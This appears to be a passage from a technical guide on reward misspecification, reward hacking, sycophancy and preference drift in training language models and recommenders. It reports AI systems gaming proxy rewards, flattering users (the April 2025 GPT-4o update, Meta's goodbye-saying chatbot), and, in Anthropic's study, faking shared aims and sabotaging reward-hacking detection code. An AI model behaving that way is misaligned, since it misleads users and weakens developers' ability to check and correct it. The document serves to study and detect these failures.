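In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how often training finds such faults. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents on each proxy, varying network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell for five of the nine, and for four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

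In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the reward is average speed, a proxy for short journeys. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then kept their speed, which raised the average even though the stopped car made no progress.

A positive correlation between proxy and true reward did not rule out hacking. Across 30 runs of a trained agent, the two rewards were usually positively correlated even in tasks where the agent hacked the proxy. Only the motorway task had a negative correlation.

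Some of these failures depend on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the glucose simulation, larger agents reduced medical risk but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was cost, though many patients would disagree with that judgement. The researchers also listed one Atari proxy as harmless, but it lowered the true reward when training ran for longer.

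Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of small grid puzzles. The model receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In a puzzle with a forbidden shortcut, GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4 without any training on the task. The researchers then trained four Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Training widened the gap between the reward and the hidden score, and neither using larger models nor prompting them to explore closed it. The researchers argue that a competent model quickly settles on a strategy that earns reward and stops exploring before it finds the safe one.

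Some failures in the untrained models were not reward hacking. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares instead of completing laps. It earned a reward of 9.4, while a Qwen model that completed laps earned 24.1, so the loop was a poor strategy even for raising the proxy reward. The prompts also did not state the goal. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Good scores could also be misleading. One model did well on a shutdown puzzle only because it mistook the shutdown square for an object to collect.

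### Meta's reward for "Love" reactions

Records of user reactions mix approval of the answer with other things. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this as

reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

Suppose α is 0.8, so the reward is 0.8 times acceptability plus 0.2 times the spurious feature. A plain, correct reply with an acceptability of 0.9 and no spurious feature gets a reward of 0.72. A flattering reply with an acceptability of 0.7 and a spurious feature of 1 gets 0.76. Training would favour the flattering reply, although acceptability has most of the weight in the reward.

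Users of Meta's AI chatbot can put a heart, called a Love reaction, on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict which replies would get one. Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of replies, so the team raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to return visits. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, since people who like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

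Before anyone trained against the reward model, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But nobody had directly optimised those versions to get hearts, so the correlation was weak evidence that the score would be reliable for replies written for that purpose.

The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using repeated best-of-4 selection and a KL penalty. In all three, the reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on the predicted heart was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. In a live test, the team assigned each user at random to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

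| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions (95% interval) | – | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in reply length | – | +1% | −2% |

The base rate is 0.1%, so the larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts. The true intervals are therefore probably wider, and the 9.7% gain may not be significant.

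With the weight of 0.3, the model ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data, where users often left hearts at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

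The word "bye" can explain only a little of the 28% gain in hearts. If it doubles the chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of replies would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. A more cheerful tone probably contributed more, since the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The live test confirmed that the proxy rose with real users, but it is unclear whether they were better served, because the reported results don't cover satisfaction or return visits.

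Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the weight of 0.3. It seems to have begun at a lower weight, since about 60% of the rise in "bye" in their figures had already happened at 0.1. For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the scores, so that a needless goodbye should earn nothing.

### Why another Meta team stopped training directly on user signals

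*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

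Users often give feedback late. They tend to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the signal model scores long answers higher than useful questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes, so the signal model scores flattery higher. A policy can easily exploit both patterns because it controls whether it asks a question or says goodbye.

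The ratio of positive to negative labels also varies by topic, for example between romantic role-play and image requests. A signal model can therefore predict a thumbs-up by recognising the topic. It can also rely on the user's mood in earlier messages. Neither shortcut helps it choose between two replies to the same message. These shortcuts are harder for a policy to exploit than a tendency to score goodbyes highly, but they make the signal model look better at judging replies than it is.

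The team also cites the failure of version 12. To check progress, they count how often a reward model scores a new version's reply above its predecessor's. Successful versions won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on user conversations but 43.7% on internal ones. In a week-long live test, it barely changed how regularly people used the characters (+0.05%). Active users did 2.9% less with them, whereas version 11 had raised this measure by 18.2%.

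Nie and colleagues do not state which rewards they used for version 12, so its failure is better evidence against optimising too hard than against user signals in particular. They now aim to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They based that limit on one clear failure among eight public versions, so other teams would need to find their own limits. They still use predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation to help choose replies for training data, which is a weaker form of optimisation against the same signals.

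### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

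Before its release, the update generally scored well on fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions and later said that this decision was wrong.

The A/B test was not independent of the reward. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies and usage patterns. A model trained to win approval would probably do well on at least the first two. The testers' doubts were vague, but they did not depend on ordinary users' approval. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch on such evidence even when the A/B results look good.

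OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and gives no figures. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Four checks and what they miss

The independent measure that developers use to decide when to stop training can also reveal hacking if it stalls or falls while the proxy keeps rising. Developers have to check it often, because Pan and colleagues found sudden failures that earlier trends did not predict.

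This comparison misses any fault that both scores share, and it can also miss rare harm. If a new behaviour ruins 2% of conversations, the win rate falls by at most about 2 percentage points, which is too little to detect with 400 comparisons.

Next, a developer runs each saved version of the model on the same prompts, sorts the replies by proxy score and reads the top 50 beside the starting model's replies. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the top replies have in common, so a hack is likely to show up there early. Reading replies at random is much less efficient. If 2.8% of replies contain "bye", a random sample of 50 has a 24% chance of missing all of them. For agents, the developer needs to read the whole transcript, because a repair copied from a project's history looks perfect in the finished code.

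Readers can overlook behaviour that is harmless in any one reply. A single goodbye seems polite, and few people notice a question that the model didn't ask. Wang and colleagues also describe models that invent plausible reasoning for an answer they reached by a shortcut. A reader will catch the invented reasoning only by checking the steps.

Counting simple features catches gradual changes that readers overlook. Useful features include length, closing phrases, questions, emojis, refusals and agreement with the user. Nie and colleagues compare such features in preferred and rejected replies before training, then track them in the model's output after each stage. Comparing the replies in Meta's heart data would have revealed the problem with "bye" before training. After training, with about 650 replies from each version, the difference between 0.72% and 2.0% would be twice its standard error.

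Counting detects only the features that someone thought to list. Reply length hardly changed in the heart experiment, so a team that monitored only length would have seen nothing wrong. Counting also does not show why a feature becomes more common. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Alternatively, the reward model may have favoured an excitable tone that tends to come with emojis.

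To find the cause, developers can vary the reward's weight and keep everything else the same. If a behaviour becomes more common each time the weight rises, the reward is probably producing it. The comparison also shows how much further gains reduce other scores. In the heart experiment, the first 9.7% gain in hearts lowered the helpfulness score by 4%, a gain of 2.4 points of hearts for each point of helpfulness lost. Raising the gain to 28% lowered helpfulness by another 12%, a gain of only 1.5 points of hearts for each point lost.

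A sweep like this misses faults in the rewards whose weights stay fixed, and any sudden change between the weights tested. It also takes a lot of computing power, since each of Meta's runs used 256 high-end processors for one to two days. Testing the weights on a smaller model takes less computing power but may miss faults that appear only in larger ones. In the motorway task, only the larger networks stopped the car.

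Pan and colleagues also tried to automate detection by measuring how much an agent's choices differed from a trusted agent's. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing gives 50%. One detector reached 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the pandemic task. Another reached 88% on the pandemic task but 57% on a different traffic task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 agents, but none of the detectors was reliable enough to replace the other checks.

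### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on one task, even in a minor way such as saying goodbye too early, might also misbehave on others. Wang and colleagues argue that this can happen because the model learns a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at Anthropic told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that the grader counted as success. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such tricks.

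At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways that the researchers had not trained it to. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

The spread from cheating to other misconduct depended on how the training presented cheating. When the prompt said that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. This is probably because the model otherwise links cheating with bad behaviour in general, having seen the two together in its training text. Preventing the cheating also prevented the spread. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests,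 but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.

The experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose tasks that were open to cheating and told the model how to cheat. It also involved deliberate exploits of coding tests, so it is little evidence that a chatbot trained on hearts would become dishonest. For coding rewards built from old tests, however, a developer who discovers such an exploit should fix the tests and go back to a version of the model saved before it learned the exploit. Further training of the model that learned it may improve only the behaviour that the safety tests cover.

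## Handling change between the training data and the present

Customers, products and opinions keep changing after the records end, so a reward that was accurate when developers built it may be wrong by the time they train on it. The right remedy depends on what changed, and a remedy for one kind of change can worsen the effects of another.

### Three kinds of change

The inputs may change. If the bank launches a mobile app, customers start asking about login errors, and the reward model has to score replies unlike any in its training data. The old judgements are still correct, but none cover the new questions. Rewording alone can also cause errors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if some rewording that keeps the meaning reverses its choice, and reports that such reversals occur.

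The value of a given output may change even when the inputs stay the same. For example, a bank's customers may still ask where to put their savings, but the reply that earned the best ratings three years ago recommends an account the bank has since closed. More records from that period would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong reply.

Finally, the optimised model may itself change what people do or prefer. If the bank's model always writes long replies, customers may come to expect them and rate a short reply as careless. New ratings then partly measure the effect of the model's earlier replies.

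### Why optimisation finds the outdated scores

A reward that is out of date on only a few outputs can still badly distort training. Suppose 2% of the model's replies recommend an account that closed after the reward data was collected, and the reward scores these replies above all others. A check on a random sample of replies would find the reward wrong on only about 2% of them. But best-of-n selection picks such a reply whenever at least one appears among the n candidates. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 28% with 16 candidates and 73% with 64.

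The old reward can also underrate replies, and this does not offset its overrating of others. If the bank has introduced a better account, the old reward gives replies about it a middling score, so training makes them rarer. The next log will then contain little evidence that they are good.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends detecting scores that have become unreliable by tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between scoring methods, and outputs that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks.

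### Giving old comparisons less weight

Ordinary DPO gives a comparison from two years ago the same influence as one from last week. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO, for records in which preferences drift. They let the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on the time t of the comparison:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2 at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁(t) − r₂(t))))

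The developer wants the scores at the present time T but has only earlier comparisons. NS-DPO fits the present scores to all of them and reduces the influence of the older ones:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × ln P(recorded preference, using the scores at time T)

As in DPO, the scores come from the change in the model's own probabilities. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 gives ordinary DPO. The newest comparisons have t = T − 1 and a weight of 1. With monthly steps and a discount of 0.95, a comparison two years older has a weight of 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29, and one five years older has a weight of about 0.05.

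Discounting old comparisons more heavily reduces the bias from drift but increases the random error, because it lowers the effective number of comparisons. Suppose the bank has collected 50 comparisons a month for five years and wants to know what share of its customers now prefer short replies. The bias in its estimate is the monthly drift multiplied by the average age of the evidence, which discounting lowers. The last two columns of the table show the combined error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares of the bias and the random error.

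| Monthly discount | Weight of a two-year-old comparison | Average age of the evidence | Error if the share drifts 0.05 points a month | Error if it drifts 0.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100% | 29.5 months | 1.7 | 14.8 |
| 0.95 | 29% | 16.1 months | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 4.0 months | 2.4 | 3.1 |

A discount of 0.8 is worse than no discount when drift is slow, but by far the best of the three when drift is fast. If the bank collected 5,000 comparisons a month instead of 50, random error would be a tenth as large and 0.8 would be best in both cases.

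Son and colleagues divide the error of their method in the same way, into a learning term and a tracking term. For a simple class of policies with k parameters, they recommend

γ = 1 − √( B / (k × T) )

where B is the total distance that the best policy's parameters move over the T steps of the record. In their synthetic test, eight parameters move a distance of about 3.14 over 100 steps, which gives a discount of about 0.94. In practice the choice mattered little there, since final accuracy was stable for discounts between 0.5 and 0.9.

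Nobody knows B in a real project. The guarantee is also weak. For a fixed B, the bound on the loss in reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for standard methods when preferences are constant. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows with the length of the record and the bound gets larger, so a longer history doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

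### What the NS-DPO experiments tested

All the drift in these experiments was simulated. In one test, Son and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 pairs of answers to 100 time steps. One reward model, PairRM, labelled the early pairs and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the pairs and tested whether it predicted ArmoRM's choices.

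When the preferences changed at step 81, only a fifth of the labels reflected the new ones, and ordinary DPO learned the old ones. With a discount of 0.95, that last fifth carries about 65% of the total weight, so the new preferences outweigh the old ones. Across this test and a similar one, discounting raised accuracy by as much as 20 points when the change was strong and late, and made no difference when the preferences did not change.

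In another test, the team gradually shifted the answers to survey questions from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO reached over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods. The simpler method of adding the time step to the prompt hardly helped.

These results show that the method works when preferences change a great deal. In the test with two reward models, discounting gave little advantage unless the models disagreed on more than about 70% of the pairs, and few companies will see their customers reverse most of their preferences in the period a log covers. In the similar test, which switched from helpfulness labels to safety labels, the team also calculated the discount from the date of the switch, with a change at step 81 giving 0.76. A developer would have to find out when preferences changed before calculating the discount this way.

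### Changed minds or noisy answers

Discounting old answers helps only if people have changed their minds. If their answers vary at random, old answers are as informative as new ones, and discounting them loses information.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected dated judgements from real people. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 of the 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

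On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it more often when each patient had several advantages. The team also fitted a separate model to each session's answers, and each person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher than for stable people, and these errors grew with time.

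Some participants seemed to use fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. The study lasted about two weeks, so it provides little evidence about drift over the years that a company's log may cover. Still, its results give developers a reason not to assume that opinions have changed when old and new ratings conflict.

Repeating comparisons offers a way to separate the two. Suppose a share q of answers changes between two showings in the same session, when real changes of mind are unlikely. If a share c of people then truly change their preference over a year and the noise stays the same, the share of answers that differ after a year is

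q + c × (1 − 2q)

If 10% of answers change when questions are repeated within a session and 18% change after a year, then c, the real change over the year, is 0.08/0.8, or 10%. Without the same-session repeats, the developer would have estimated the change at 18%.

Keswani and colleagues found that slower responses went with less stable answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to infer someone's current preferences from a few recent choices, without retraining the reward model. Its theory shows that adding response times makes it possible to recover the person's reward function. Its experiments used synthetic data and records of human decisions. The method may be harder to apply to ratings of long texts, because response times also depend on how much there is to read.

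### Rewarding research ideas by predicted citations

Citations accumulate slowly, so change between the training data and the present is a serious problem for anyone who uses them as a reward. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used it to reward a second model for proposing research ideas.

The dataset starts from 2.1 million papers published up to the end of 2024. Raw citation counts favour old papers and busy fields, so each pair contains papers from the same subfield and a similar date. Pairs qualify if their counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 30 and 22 fails the 30% threshold. This gave 720,341 pairs. The judge reads only titles, abstracts and dates, and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the more-cited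 paper.

In tests, a judge had to choose the correct paper from each pair in both orders of presentation, so independent guesses would score 25%. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four trained judges. The papers from 2025 are later than all the training pairs, and the biology papers come from a field and a website that the training pairs do not cover.

| Model that became the judge | Papers up to 2024 | Papers from 2025 | Biology papers |
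|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.9 | 72.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.5 | 73.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 80.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 70.6 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that the learned judgement extends to future papers. The Qwen3 results support this, but four of the five Qwen2.5 judges lost 7 to 8 points on papers from 2025, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The 32-billion-parameter judge lost 12 points in computer science and only 2 in physics, as we would expect if taste changes faster in computer science.

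The Qwen3 models came out in the summer of 2025, nearly a year after Qwen2.5, so their training data may cover more of the topics that became popular that year. They still scored 80% and 81% on papers from September to December, after their release, so they had not simply memorised the papers. A newer base model may therefore help a judge stay accurate as topics change, even when it is trained on old judgements.

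The two time periods are not strictly comparable, however. The team counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when they were at most 19 months old. In computer science and physics, the winner needed a lead of at least 32 citations, the same as for older papers. A paper that gains such a lead so quickly is probably a clear success, which may make the later pairs easier to judge.

The judge could also have learned to recognise famous authors or fashionable topics from the text. To test this, the team compared papers linked to the same computer scientist and papers on very similar topics. Training still improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points.

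### What past citations leave out

Even an accurate prediction of citations does not measure future value. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first. The test on papers from 2025 can't detect this weakness, because it also counts early citations. A judge trained on past counts may also recommend a topic because it was about to grow in 2022, even though hundreds of groups are already working on it now.

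The record also contains only finished papers, which rarely report ideas that failed in the laboratory, so the judge has little evidence of what makes an idea fail. A model optimised to write abstracts that the judge scores highly can therefore describe an experiment that would never work.

The second model's results do not settle this. Given 200 papers, the larger version proposed a follow-up idea for each, and three other language models preferred its idea to the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases. But nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the three models, like the judge, were choosing which idea would get more citations. They pick the more cited paper in 84.4% of real pairs, but those papers were not written to win such a comparison.

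The win rate was already 73.0% when the judge was a language model with no training on citations, so almost three-quarters of the lead over an even split came without that training.

### When different people do the judging

A change of audience can make a reward less accurate, as much as the passage of time can. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TIGER* by having two PhD researchers and three language models rate the same 2,000 research ideas. They fitted a separate reward model to each judge's ratings, then tested how often it ordered pairs of ideas the same way as each of the others. Because the ideas were the same, changes in the inputs cannot explain most of the differences.

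| Ratings used to fit the reward model | Agreement with PhD researcher 1 | Agreement with PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher's | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other researcher's | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra's | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash's | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Reward models fitted to a language model's ratings did much worse, and one did worse than guessing. Yet the one fitted to Haiku's ratings agreed with Haiku on 91.7% of pairs. A high score on held-out data from the old judge is therefore no evidence that the reward model will agree with a new one. Part of the gap may be because the language models scored six qualities separately, while the researchers gave a single overall rating.

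Gu and colleagues offer individual ratings as an alternative to citations. They trained idea generators on each researcher's ratings, and the researchers preferred the generators' ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance.

### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

Optimisation moves a model's answers away from those the reward model was trained on, so a natural remedy is to collect judgements on the new answers and refit the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs in place of human raters. The team then fitted a new reward model, much smaller than the gold model, and optimised the policy against it.

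Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, and the gold score rose. For most variants, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample, though it takes more compute with every round.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, presumably because training with the new reward model did not remove behaviour learned from the old one. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

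The advice to keep all the comparisons is compatible with the case for discounting old ones, because different things changed in the two experiments. In the first, the gold model's preferences stayed fixed for all four rounds and only the answers changed, so every old comparison was still correct and discounting would have discarded good evidence. In Son and colleagues' tests, the preferences changed and the old labels became wrong.

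A developer who does not know which change has happened can hold out the newest comparisons, train several reward models with different discounts on older judgements, and test each model's accuracy on the held-out comparisons. If none is more accurate than a model that gives the older judgements a full weight of 1, those judgements are probably still valid.

### Fresh feedback in a video app

Some companies can skip the reward model and train directly on what users do. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, compared the two approaches with live users. Its recommender generates codes for the next video much as a language model generates words. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for three versions of the new recommender, relative to the previous system.

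| Change in the main app | Reward model | Direct user feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Fresh feedback did slightly better than the reward model on time spent in the app and much worse on likes, comments and forwards. This is weak evidence about the effect of freshness, because the two rewards also measure different things. The reward model combines several goals, while the feedback reward depends mainly on how long a user watched a video compared with other videos of similar length in that user's history. The best quarter of videos in a batch get +1, videos users marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. The report gives no confidence intervals, so the difference of 0.03 points in time spent may be noise.

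The Kuaishou team argues that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking. These rewards do avoid errors in a fitted reward model, but viewing time is still a proxy, and a recommender could raise it by showing videos that keep people waiting for an ending that never comes.

Another comparison from the same company is more informative because it kept the feedback reward and the number of training examples about the same and changed only which recommender's choices users were reacting to. When all the examples came from Kuaishou's older recommender, video views fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. When the examples included reactions to the new recommender's choices, views rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. Time in the app rose in both cases, but more in the second. Feedback on a model's current outputs seems to be more useful for training than the same amount of feedback on another system's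 outputs.

### When feedback contains the model's own influence

Feedback on a model's own outputs also has a drawback, because people can react only to what the model shows them. In a separate test where the new recommender handled all requests from a group of users, views of new videos with no audience yet fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in a lighter version of it. The new design, rather than the feedback reward, may have caused the drop, since both changed at once. Either way, the next log would contain less evidence about new videos, and collecting logs more often would not replace the missing evidence.

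Random exposure can fill such a gap, but it can't undo a change in the users themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this case. Reinforcement learning usually scores every action with a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead use one reward function for each state of a person's preferences, and let the system's actions move the person from one state to another. The same action can then have different values at different times, and the system can raise its score by changing the person. The paper shows that existing training methods may reward such influence.

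Suppose a news assistant sends a reader a balanced or an alarming summary every week for four weeks. At first she values a balanced summary at 6 and an alarming one at 4. After one alarming summary, she values a balanced one at 2 and an alarming one at 9. The better choice depends on whether the developer scores the summaries by her original preferences or her changed ones.

| Preferences used for scoring | Four balanced summaries | Four alarming summaries |
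|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at the start | 24 | 16 |
| Her preferences when she reads each summary | 24 | 31 |
| Her preferences after a week of alarming summaries | 8 | 36 |

Weekly ratings correspond to the middle row, so they favour the assistant that changed her. A reward fitted before the launch corresponds to the top row and does not favour that assistant. Discounting the old data in this case would remove the only evidence of what she wanted before the assistant influenced her. But old preferences are not always the right ones. Someone who learns more about a subject may have good reasons to want different news, and the developer cannot determine from any amount of data which preferences the system should serve.

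Training that scores each summary separately does not directly reward a summary's effect on later ratings. But a developer who tests two versions for a month and keeps the one with better final ratings is rewarding that effect, even if unintentionally.

To detect whether a new model has changed how its users judge replies, a developer can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old model for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same set of replies. If their ratings differ, the new model has probably changed its users' judgement. The ratings could also differ because the new model drove some kinds of users away, so the developer should compare how many users left each group. The group on the old model also provides fresh feedback that the new model hasn't influenced, although the old model still has.

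## Testing the gain on new data

Most of the checks described so far reuse old records, but developers can also test a gain on data from after training. They can score the model once on a later holdout period, have it predict events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, or randomly assign users to the old or the new model.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Later holdout period, opened once | Whether the score holds up on later records that played no part in training or selection | Whether a higher score means better work |
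| Forward test on undecided events | Whether the model predicts outcomes that could not have leaked | Whether acting on the predictions would pay |
| Randomised trial with users | Whether the new model caused a change in the measured outcome | Effects that nobody measured or that appear after the trial |

A holdout set from a later period is the quickest test because its outcomes already exist. The model may have seen those outcomes in training, so the period has to start after its knowledge cutoff. The developer also needs to define a pass in advance. The options rule whose Sharpe ratio fell to 0.26 on Zhang's holdout set still met eight of nine requirements there. It made money even at double the assumed trading costs. But Zhang rejected it because its average profit per trade had fallen by about 90% and it lost money in one half of the period. He used up another holdout set before measuring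 the trading costs that the result depended on, and now requires them to be measured first.

In a forward test, the model answers questions before the outcomes exist. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for forecasters, though it is too slow for comparing models quickly. They also warn that a forecaster can reach the top of a ranking by gambling. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election with even odds. Answering 50% throughout gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Answering as if one candidate were certain to win gives either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but puts the forecaster at the top half the time. A forward test therefore needs questions about many unrelated events.

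Only a randomised trial includes the reactions of real users. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, so a clear difference in their results comes from the model. This reasoning fails if the groups affect each other. For example, if a shop's model helps half its sellers write better listings, those sellers may gain only by taking customers from the other half.

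### Why the outcome must differ from the reward

Testing on new data does not correct a faulty reward. Meta's chatbot received more heart reactions in a randomised trial even though it also said goodbye for no reason. The trial counted the same reactions that the reward predicted. The favourable A/B test before the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness. AdLlama's trial showed an increase in clicks, which its reward also predicted, but did not establish an increase in sales.

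The measured outcome should therefore be closer to the true objective than the reward is, and should not share the reward's known faults. The bank could count how many customers write again about the same problem within a week. But customers who give up in frustration don't write again either, so staff should also check a sample of replies for correctness.

### How much data a test needs

A result is significant at the usual two-sided 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over T years, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√T, so the expected result of a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of S reaches the threshold after

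T = (1.96 / S)² years

For a true ratio of 0.5, that is 15.4 years. A strategy tested for that long has only a 50% chance of passing, because its measured result is as likely to fall below the expected value as above it. For an 80% chance, the expected result must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, which takes (2.80/S)² years, or 31.4 years for a ratio of 0.5.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected result reaches the threshold | Years for an 80% chance of passing | Chance of passing after one year |
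|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31.4 | 7% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 85% |

A short live test is thus much better at refuting a claim of a very large gain than at confirming a modest one. If a backtest gives a Sharpe ratio of 3 and the first live year gives 0.2, the backtest estimate was almost certainly wrong. But one year of results is very little evidence for whether the true ratio is 0 or 0.5.

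Click rates are far easier to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₂ − p₁)² views

Detecting a rise from 3.1% to 3.3% takes about 122,000 views in each group. A service with a million views a day in each group collects them in about three hours, while the trader has to wait decades because each trading day happens only once.

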